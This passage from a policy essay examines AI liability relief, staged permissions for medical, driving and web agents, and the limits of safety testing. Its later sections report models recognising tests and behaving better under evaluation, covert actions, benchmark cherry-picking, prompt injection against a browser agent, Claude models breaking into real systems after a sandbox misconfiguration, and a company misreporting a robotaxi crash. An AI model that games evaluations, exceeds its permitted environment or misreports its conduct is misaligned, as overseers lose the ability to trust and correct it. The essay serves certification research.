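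### Does uncertain liability deter careful companies?

The argument for relief begins with the difficulty of predicting what a jury will consider reasonable. A careful developer might delay a useful product, or refuse to let it treat the most complicated patients, for fear of an undeserved lawsuit. With a clear standard, the developer would know what to do, and protection from lawsuits would make up for the expense of meeting it.

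The RISE Act's findings assert that unclear liability "impedes the responsible integration" of AI into professional work. They also describe AI as increasingly common in healthcare, law and finance, where developers do not yet have the protection the bill would give them. Both claims could be true if clearer liability would make adoption even faster, but the findings do not estimate by how much.

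Uncertainty can also make companies more careful, as a noisy safety test does in Zhang and Xu's model. A developer that is unsure how much care a jury will require has a reason to take a little more than seems necessary. But if the uncertainty becomes so great that extra care hardly affects the verdict, the developer gains little from being careful and might do better to leave the market or accept the risk of liability.

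Medicine provides some evidence that liability can cause excessive caution. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied the American military health system, where active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue over careless treatment but family members treated there could. It found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. However, an AI developer might respond to immunity quite differently, because military doctors still answer to their superiors and professional boards and have no shareholders who profit from cutting corners.

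The promised standard may not be clear either. In Connecticut and Ohio, each IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own way of measuring it. The state must approve each IVO, but approved IVOs could still differ, and a developer could choose the one whose tests it found easiest. The tests may also measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it "remains notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

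### Fewer injuries but less compensation

Even when liability relief makes a product safer, the people the product injures can end up worse off as a group. Suppose the dosing software injures 10 patients a year, each injury causes $2 million in losses, and half of the patients win their lawsuits. The developer pays $10 million, and patients bear the other $10 million.

Testing and correcting the software for kidney patients would cost $5 million a year and prevent 4 of the injuries. This is worth doing because it would avoid $8 million of harm. But it would reduce the developer's payments by only $4 million, so the developer does not do it. Suppose a certificate requires this work and brings some form of relief.

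| Relief for a certified developer | Developer's cost if it does the work | Does it do the work? | Harm left with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11 million | No | $10 million |
| Certificate as evidence, so that 45% of patients win | $10.4 million | No | $10 million |
| Certificate as evidence, so that 40% of patients win | $9.8 million | Yes | $7.2 million |
| Cap of $500,000 per patient | $6.5 million | Yes | $10.5 million |
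| Immunity | $5 million | Yes | $12 million |

Immunity prevents four injuries, but it leaves the six remaining patients with $12 million of uncompensated harm, $2 million more than all ten bore before. Patients do best with the weakest relief that changes the developer's decision. In this example, letting juries see the certificate changes that decision if it lowers patients' success rate in court below about 42%. A legislature could hardly predict that threshold, which is a reason to start with weak relief and strengthen it only if developers do not respond.

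The result also depends on what the developer would have done anyway. If the work cost only $3 million, the developer would do it without relief, because it would save $4 million in payments. Immunity would then give the developer a $6 million windfall, entirely at the expense of injured patients.

Relief can also weaken the incentive to do anything the standard doesn't require. Suppose a further correction would cost $1 million and prevent two more injuries. A developer without protection would save $2 million by making the correction, so it would make it. An immune developer would save nothing, and one with the $500,000 cap would save only $500,000, so neither would make it. Hospitals might still demand the improvement to protect their patients and reputations, as the travel agencies do in Tsoy's model. If they didn't, the developer would have no financial reason to exceed the standard,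 like a carmaker whose car has just reached a step in the fuel tax.

Supporters of relief can reply that none of these laws protects reckless companies, and that Connecticut and Ohio withhold relief from a developer that fails to make a required correction. These conditions help when the IVO finds the problem, but they give the developer little reason to look for problems the IVO has missed. Ohio's duty to disclose newly identified risks could even make it safer for the developer not to look.

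### Standards that fall behind

A jury can hold a company to what was reasonable at the time of the injury, even if the company followed its industry's usual practice. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats lacked working radios that would have picked up weather warnings. Most tugs did not yet carry them. The judge wrote that a whole industry might have lagged in adopting a new safety device. A certificate based on the industry's usual practice would have protected the owners.

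AI standards could become outdated much faster than standards for tugboats. Ohio's bill would let an IVO change its tests as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to object. It would also require the attorney general to revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete. Connecticut requires IVOs to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in its training data or intended use. But a model can become less acceptable without changing, for example when researchers discover a new way to make it reveal patients' records.

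The form of relief determines how much harm an outdated standard can do. In Connecticut, the patient could tell the jury that the IVO's tests were out of date and ask it to ignore them. Under Ohio's bill, that argument would not be enough, because the bill does not list using an outdated test among the grounds for defeating the presumption. Stronger relief therefore requires more frequent updates to the standard.

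### Making developers pay for all harm

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a model bill based on strict liability. Under strict liability, an injured person generally does not have to prove carelessness. For example, a patient suing an AI developer over an overdose would only need to prove that the developer's software caused it.

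In the example of ten injured patients, a strictly liable developer would pay $20 million a year without the kidney work and $17 million with it, including the cost of the work, so it would choose to make the software safer. It would also make the further $1 million correction, which would save it $4 million. Patients would receive full compensation, and the developer would have no certificate to game. The regulator would not need to know which precautions were best, because the developer would have a reason to find out.

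The main drawback of strict liability is that the developer's yearly cost would rise from $10 million to $17 million. The developer might charge more or withdraw the software, and if the software prevents more overdoses than it causes, patients could be less safe without it. Because the developer pays for the injuries but cannot charge for every injury it prevents, a product can be good for patients and still lose money. Supporters of relief can fairly say that strict liability would discourage some products worth having. Opponents can reply that relief would not remove those costs but shift them to patients, where they are harder to see.

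Like insurance, strict liability works poorly for disasters that cost more than the developer could pay. It may also be hard to prove which AI system caused a harm when several agents were involved. Checks before an accident, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, could therefore be useful even if every developer were strictly liable.

A government could combine the two approaches by making developers liable without proof of carelessness and letting certified ones limit their total payments to a large sum that they must insure. Victims would have a reliable source of compensation for most accidents, and certified developers would know their maximum loss. Congress set a similar limit for anti-terrorism products.

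### What happened with earlier safe harbours

Congress passed the SAFETY Act of 2002 so that fear of lawsuits would not keep anti-terrorism products off the market. The Department of Homeland Security reviews a product or service, such as a scanner or a stadium's security plan, and can offer two levels of protection. "Designation" caps the seller's liability for a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department requires the seller to carry. "Certification" adds a presumption that the seller has a complete defence, which a victim can overcome only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's dealings with the department.

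The protection did not remove all uncertainty. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM argued that the Act protected it because the concert's security firm held a certification. MGM sued more than a thousand victims for a ruling that it was not liable, then agreed to pay up to $800 million before any court had decided whether the Act applied. Another company's certification did not give MGM the quick, predictable result that supporters of safe harbours hope for.

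The number of companies that apply for SAFETY Act protection can indicate that they value it, but doesn't measure whether it makes anyone safer. Terrorist attacks are too rare for a count of them to be much use. Unannounced tests of protected and unprotected products would be more informative, as road tests were for Volkswagen's diesel cars.

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies an affirmative defence to lawsuits over data breaches. The company must prove that it had and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When a framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version, which partly solves the problem of standards going out of date. The company does not need to be certified in advance, which saves the cost of an audit, but it cannot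 be sure it qualifies until a court examines its records after a breach.

To test whether the Act improved security, researchers could compare companies that operate mainly in Ohio with similar companies in nearby states, before and after 2018. Independent scans for unpatched software would be a better measure of security than the number of reported breaches, which is unreliable because a company with better security may also detect more breaches.

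Medical safe harbours have produced more direct evidence. In the 1990s Maine let doctors in several specialties use their compliance with official guidelines as an affirmative defence, but defendants hardly ever used it. *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety* (Kachalia et al., 2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that a similar rule would have changed who won in only about 1% of them.

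Such a rule would have taken little compensation from injured patients, but it would also have given doctors little reason to follow the guidelines. Many disputes involved situations that the guidelines did not cover, or doctors who had not followed them. An AI certificate could have the same weakness if it covered only a few risks. Ohio's bill limits relief to the risks that an IVO checks. This protects patients injured in other ways, but a developer sued mostly over those other injuries would gain little from a certificate.

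## AI systems that already earn permissions in stages

In Utah, doctors check less of a medical AI system's work as its record grows, which is a more immediate reward for the company than a safe harbour. California has licensed driverless cars in stages for longer, and websites and AI developers now set their own conditions for giving AI systems permissions.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, an AI service, began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. A patient pays $4, picks a medicine from a list of about 190 and answers questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The software may not start a treatment, change one or prescribe controlled drugs.

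The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages. Doctors review the first 250 patients' prescription renewals before the pharmacy gets them, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Spread over 190 medicines, the first 250 patients would provide an average of just over one test per medicine. Nonalgorithmic describes a stricter version, in which the count restarts for each group of medicines. The agreement lists nine groups, so the average would rise to about 12 reviewed requests per medicine before the software could act alone.

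The plan for these stages lists several benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no required scores. Legion Health, which has a similar agreement for psychiatric medicines, must reach a set score to leave the first stage, TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports. One of Doctronic's benchmarks is the share of eligible requests that the software approves, which the company could raise by making the software less careful. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish the date of each promotion and the results that justified it, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*.

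Doctronic's initial evidence came from a different task. The company told Fortune (2026) that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time, but in its proposal to the state, that figure refers to treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations rather than renewals. Two of the study's authors founded Doctronic.

In the first five months of Utah's prescription refill pilot, Doctronic's AI software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which then went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

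The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor, because a case got a second opinion only if the first doctor had objected. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first one accepted. If the second doctor had objected to 5% of those, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the software's recommendations. It would be fairer to compare how often doctors disagree with the software and how often they disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree among themselves, but it gives no figures.

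The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the software had collected. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, are safe only with regular blood tests. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, cited by Nonalgorithmic, note that public documents do not show whether the software can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. A reviewer cannot notice a bad blood test that the software did not collect. The software did refer some patients to a doctor because they needed new laboratory work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

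An investigation by the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project revealed later figures. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the software on safety grounds. If those 13 were among the 600 or so, the rate of such disagreements was about 2%, close to the 3% in the five-month results. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

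Doctors also thought that 31% of the cases passed to them, or about 9% of all cases, did not need a doctor. A co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This could save patients trouble, but the doctors would then have reviewed a version no longer in use. The Utah office has said publicly that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it.

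### Who can stop the pilot

The agreement does not specify any result that would return Doctronic to an earlier stage. If the company breaks its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the five people overseeing the pilot were AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor still approved every renewal, according to News From The States. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

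The state removed one drug from the list, tightened the requirements on patients' records and had Doctronic clarify liability in its terms. Doctronic had good reason to cooperate with an office that could end the agreement at will, so the changes are some evidence that the privilege influenced the company's behaviour. Nobody has measured whether they prevented any injuries.

The privilege has drawbacks for patients. They can still sue, but the agreement excuses the software from the usual duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. The company's terms also cap damages and require arbitration, according to an article in JAMA Internal Medicine. A patient with a good claim could find it hard to prove and expensive to pursue.

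The office may soon have far more to supervise. It mentions about 40 new proposals in its slides, and Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs to its list. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted product without facing as much scrutiny as it did originally.

### A narrower task for the acne software

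Nolla Health's acne software, which began work on 5 October 2026, can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 or so, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the software issues prescriptions itself and doctors review them afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. To advance to the next stage, the software must meet the state's 95% standard as well as reach the required number of patients, and a serious failure still returns it to full review.

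Before the launch, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases, according to company figures in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The short list probably protects patients more than this level of agreement does. Like restrictions on novice drivers, it prevents harm by keeping the software out of the most dangerous situations, even if the software's judgement never improves. A poorly chosen acne cream will usually do less damage than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, and Doctronic's list includes several blood thinners.

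Utah can suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the software might count as a medical device, in which case it could need permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration. The FDA could therefore end a privilege that Utah granted.

### What 100 clean cases prove

Suppose doctors find no errors in the software's first 100 prescriptions. Its true error rate could still be well above zero, because a system that makes occasional errors will sometimes get through 100 cases without one. If the error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

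(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95% upper limit. The table also shows how much a single error raises it.

| Cases reviewed | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

After 500 cases without an error, an error rate of 0.6% is still possible. At 10,000 prescriptions a month, that would be 60 errors. That rate may be acceptable if the usual error is a cream that is slightly too strong, but not if it is a dangerous dose of a heart drug. To show that an error happens less than once in 10,000 cases, a company would need 30,000 cases without one.

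These limits hold only if doctors notice every error. If they notice only half, the limits double, to 6% after 100 clean cases and 1.2% after 500. The limits also require that later patients resemble the early ones and that the company not change the software.

The number of cases the doctors review matters more than the number the software handles. Doctronic's agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000 patients' renewals in the second stage, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10%. Finding no errors in 1,000 cases would put the estimated upper limit on the error rate at 0.3%, compared with 3% for a sample of 100.

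A pass mark is just as sensitive to small sample sizes. Software that doctors agree with 93% of the time falls short of Nolla's 95% standard, but it would have a 29% chance of scoring 95% or better in a trial of 100 cases. With 500 cases, that chance falls below 5%.

Light review can also be slow to catch a system that gets worse. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update causes serious errors in 1% of them. A monthly check of 5% covers 50 renewals and has only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten with errors. Doctors should therefore return to checking every case for a while after each significant update.

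### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a trained driver, testing it with nobody at the wheel, and deploying it to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether the cars may carry passengers and charge fares.

To test without a driver, a company must certify that it has tried the car in controlled conditions like those on its planned routes. It also needs a remote link to the car and a plan for dealing with the police. To deploy the car, the company must submit test results and certify that the car is safe for public roads. The DMV reviews these documents but does not run its own driving test.

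In 2025 the DMV proposed that companies also complete at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage. Under the 3/n rule, a car that covered 50,000 miles without a crash could still be crashing about once every 17,000 miles, roughly 30 times as often as American drivers have police-reported crashes. Deaths are rarer still, and Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in RAND's *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without one to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

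In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

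Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and it did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video ten days after the meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise could still test with a driver, which put it back at the first stage.

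Cruise denied hiding the video. A law firm it hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the whole recording, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The staff knew about the dragging and chose not to point it out. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors, its main owner, stopped funding the taxi business that December.

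The DMV acted much more decisively than OSHA did after deaths at its member sites. Cruise's silence may have made this easier, because the DMV could punish a misleading account without first working out how safe the cars were on average. But the DMV relied on the company for evidence and might not have learned about the dragging had another agency not known. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a formal notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, which provides a newer source of evidence that the companies don't control.

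Waymo kept its permits and has the longest driverless record. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. By September 2025 Waymo had reached 127 million driverless miles and put the reduction at about 90%. Companies must report crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders can check Waymo's count, but the estimate for human drivers is more open to dispute. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has driven far less and recalled its software several times in 2025.

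A low crash rate can hide a specific fault. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. Nobody was hurt, so a certificate based on injuries would not have revealed the problem.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the company told federal regulators the same day. What happened to Cruise gave Waymo a strong reason to report the crash quickly, though it might have done so anyway.

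### Which agents may enter a website

Most websites have only two stages for AI agents, blocked and admitted. Perplexity, an AI search company, went from admitted to blocked in August 2025, when Cloudflare removed it from its list of verified bots. Cloudflare had created new websites, told nobody about them and set them to refuse all bots, but Perplexity's service still described their contents when Cloudflare's staff asked about them. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was disguising its software to get past blocks. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed another company's traffic to it, and that fetching a page for a user is different from collecting pages in bulk.

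Cloudflare tested Perplexity's bot without warning, as engineers had tested Volkswagen's cars when they exposed its emissions cheating. Cloudflare checked whether the bot identified itself and obeyed website owners, but an agent could do both and still buy its user the wrong thing. Visa and Mastercard also check identity, and Mastercard does this by registering agents before they can pay through its system.

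Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's account and shop. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and of putting customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that an agent should have the same rights as the customer it acts for, and that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements.

Both sides had a point. Researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, had shown in August 2025 that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet hand over a user's email address and a one-time login code. But Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product ignores the advertisements. Amazon also has its own shopping agent, which can buy goods from other shops' websites.

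In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its AI browser, Comet, out of customers' Amazon accounts, and an appeals court put the order on hold within days. The judge reasoned that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. On that view, even an agent that passes every safety test has no right to enter an account without the platform's consent.

Zhang and Xu propose a certification that would require an agent to have the user's clear and revocable permission, keep reliable records, limit its traffic and collect minimal data. Amazon could then refuse an agent that disguised itself, but would have to admit one that met these conditions. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agent traffic, which could let a shop slow down or suspend agents without affecting human customers.

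An outsider can partly tell whether a platform sets its standard for safety or commercial reasons. A platform concerned about safety could publish its entry requirements, admit competitors' agents that meet them, and hold its own agent to the same rules. Amazon asks outside agents to identify themselves, which is a safety rule, and to respect its decision about whether to admit them. The second condition lets Amazon refuse any agent for any reason, so it can exclude an agent for commercial reasons even when its safety concern is genuine.

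### Release gates and vetted users

AI developers also expand the use of their own models in stages. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

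OpenAI writes the standard, gathers the evidence and makes the decision. It also benefits from approving a model, since staff can use a stronger model to speed up research and customers pay for released models. The company has shown it will accept some delay, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. Figures on how many models its reviews held back, and for how long, would help outsiders judge how strict the reviews are.

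Staff use can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss, because staff give the model real work. But employees are skilled, mostly want the model to succeed and rarely try to misuse it, so a clean record with them is weak evidence of what will happen when millions of strangers have access.

OpenAI's scheme for security researchers certifies the user instead of the AI system, and a researcher who misuses the more permissive model can lose access to it. This is sensible when the main danger is a malicious user, since the same technique can help one person repair a computer system and another break into it. But certifying the user does not show that the AI system is safe, whereas aviation authorities check both the pilot and the aircraft.

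Certifying the user can increase the danger from a faulty model. An honest researcher might ask an agent to test one company's network, and the agent might attack another company's by mistake. Because the agent would have fewer refusals built in, it could do more damage before anyone noticed. A developer offering such access therefore needs to limit what the agent can reach as well as check who is using it.

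### What a comparison group would add

Doctronic reports no adverse events, but that result could easily have come from chance. If renewals by ordinary doctors caused serious harm once in every 1,000 cases, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no serious harm in 600 renewals. For software twice as dangerous, the chance would still be 30%.

The software also handles the easy cases and refers the hard ones to doctors. Its error rate on the easy cases could therefore be lower than the doctors' overall rate even if it were worse than doctors at every kind of case. Patients who choose an AI service may also differ from other patients, which could bias the comparison.

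Utah could deal with both problems by randomly sending willing patients' requests to either the software or a doctor, then having independent clinicians compare the results. Serious harm would be too rare to compare, because detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would take more than 23,000 patients in each group. But the trial could measure a more common mistake, such as renewing a drug without a needed blood test. If doctors made that mistake in 5% of cases and the software in 7.5%, about 1,500 patients in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Doctronic received more than 2,300 requests in nine months, so a trial of that size is feasible.

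This trial would show whether the software is as safe as a doctor, but not whether the promise of lighter review had led the company to make it safer. To learn that, Utah could run the kind of trial OSHA never ran, randomly choosing which proposed products stay under full review regardless of their results. But the products differ so much that the trial would detect only a large effect.

Splitting one company's medicines between lighter and full review would not work well either, because the same software handles all of them. An improvement made to earn lighter review of blood-pressure drugs would probably also benefit patients taking antidepressants.

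Waymo's record has a comparison group of human drivers, which makes it much better evidence of safety than Doctronic's. But it provides little evidence about whether California's permits made the cars safer, because Waymo has also grown in states with looser rules, using much the same technology. The best evidence that the permits mattered is that Cruise's cars left the road three weeks after the crash.

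## Whether safety tests of AI can support a certificate

Utah and California judge AI systems partly by how they perform in real use. A certifier that had to decide before then would need to rely on tests. Tests are quick and can cover dangers that nobody wants to discover through real use, but a good result can mislead. The developer may have chosen it from many results, the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, or the product may have changed since.

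### Picking the best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which visitors compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site had let a few large developers test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

When a developer tests 27 versions of a system, the best score will usually be too high, even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. If luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best will be about 20 points too high on average. The same thing can happen in a pass-or-fail safety test. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 5% chance of passing. A developer that privately tries 27 equally unsafe versions has a 75% chance of at least one pass, if the attempts are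 independent, and can then show the certifier only that one.

American carmakers avoid this problem because they have to report every valid fuel-economy run. An AI certifier would also need developers to register each version before testing it. Otherwise only the developer would know how many versions had failed.

Large developers also had the advantage of receiving more data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely available weights shared 30%. In one experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar questions. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer. The Arena's operators disputed some of the findings and defended private testing.

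A certificate also has to cover the product that customers get. A version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place in the Arena in April 2025, but the version Meta released to the public came 32nd.

Some models do well on a test because they have seen the questions. Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested models on roughly 1,200 new problems written to match a popular public set (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The best models of the time did about equally well on both. A certifier can limit memorisation by writing new questions for each round of testing and keeping them secret.

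These studies measured ability rather than safety. But a high place in the Arena already brings developers publicity and customers, and a safety test that led to protection from lawsuits would give them even more reason to select their results.

### Models that recognise a test

Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if the model can tell a test from real work. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected the emissions test, but an AI model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it. Tests often contain clues, such as invented companies or unusually convenient chances to misbehave.

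In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at telling them apart.

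Some models also write that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester. That rate depends on how realistic the test is, and it omits any suspicion the model does not write down. Anthropic therefore also suppressed activity inside the model that was associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases, so part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test.

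Training can improve a model's safety score and also make the model more likely to identify a situation as a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that training OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user, reduced them from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But after the training the model also mentioned being in a test more often, and it behaved better in the cases where it mentioned this. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

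An AI agent that behaves better when it suspects a test could be certified despite failing the standard in real use. Suppose the standard allows an agent to break a rule in 3% of cases, and an agent breaks it in 4% of the cases it takes to be real but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the test cases, it will break the rule in 2% of them and pass. If it states its suspicion in only 13% of the test cases, a certifier that excluded those cases would estimate the true rate at 2.3% and still pass the agent.

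Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a warning from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough by itself. A certifier could copy its test cases from real work, which would make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Unannounced checks in ordinary use would also help, like the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

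### A simulation connected to the internet

A model can also behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere, because its actions appear to have no real consequences. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

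Although the exercise was to break into systems, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

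A certifier that counted these break-ins as ordinary failures might overestimate how often the models would attack a system they believed was real, but one that dismissed them would miss the models' failure to stop when the evidence contradicted their instructions. To measure these two problems separately, the certifier could run the same task several times in a sealed environment, changing only the signs that the surroundings are real.

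The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a configuration mistake cannot explain it. In all five incidents, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products. A certificate for a product would therefore also need tests with those safeguards on.

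Anthropic's search for incidents also shows that a review of logs can miss some. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, and Anthropic noticed the set only while gathering material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. Since a Claude model was judging other Claude models, it would still be useful for an outsider to check a sample.

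### What should end a certificate

A certifier should recheck a product when it gets new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), tools, instructions or uses.

Even slight changes to a model's weights can make it less safe. In 2023 Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. Further training on harmless data also weakened the model's safeguards, though by less. A company could therefore accidentally make a customer-service agent less safe by training it to handle refunds.

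Changing an AI product's instructions can change its behaviour while the weights stay the same. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company blamed an update, active for about 16 hours, that had added old instructions, and said the underlying model was not the cause. A certificate that depended only on the weights would have remained valid.

| Change | Example | Suitable check |
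|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer switches to a newer model | Repeat all the tests |
| New tool | A support agent gains the power to delete accounts | Test the tool alone and with the agent's other tools |
| New instructions | The company tells the agent to ask for human help less often | Repeat the automated tests and have people review changed results |
| New use | A hospital uses a scheduling agent to sort patients by urgency | Gather new evidence for that task |

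Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes like these can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals. They would review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for smaller changes.

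Retesting on a fixed schedule alone would be too slow. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a joint service from AIUC and the American accountants' institute includes quarterly retests of AI agents. If an agent changed on a random day between quarterly tests, the change would go untested for an average of six and a half weeks. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day would make about 45,000 in that time.

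A grantor could keep developers from delaying safety fixes by letting them install urgent ones immediately, as long as people supervise the agent more closely until the certifier has tested the new version. Removing a tool would usually need a much lighter check than adding one.

### How much an outside review can establish

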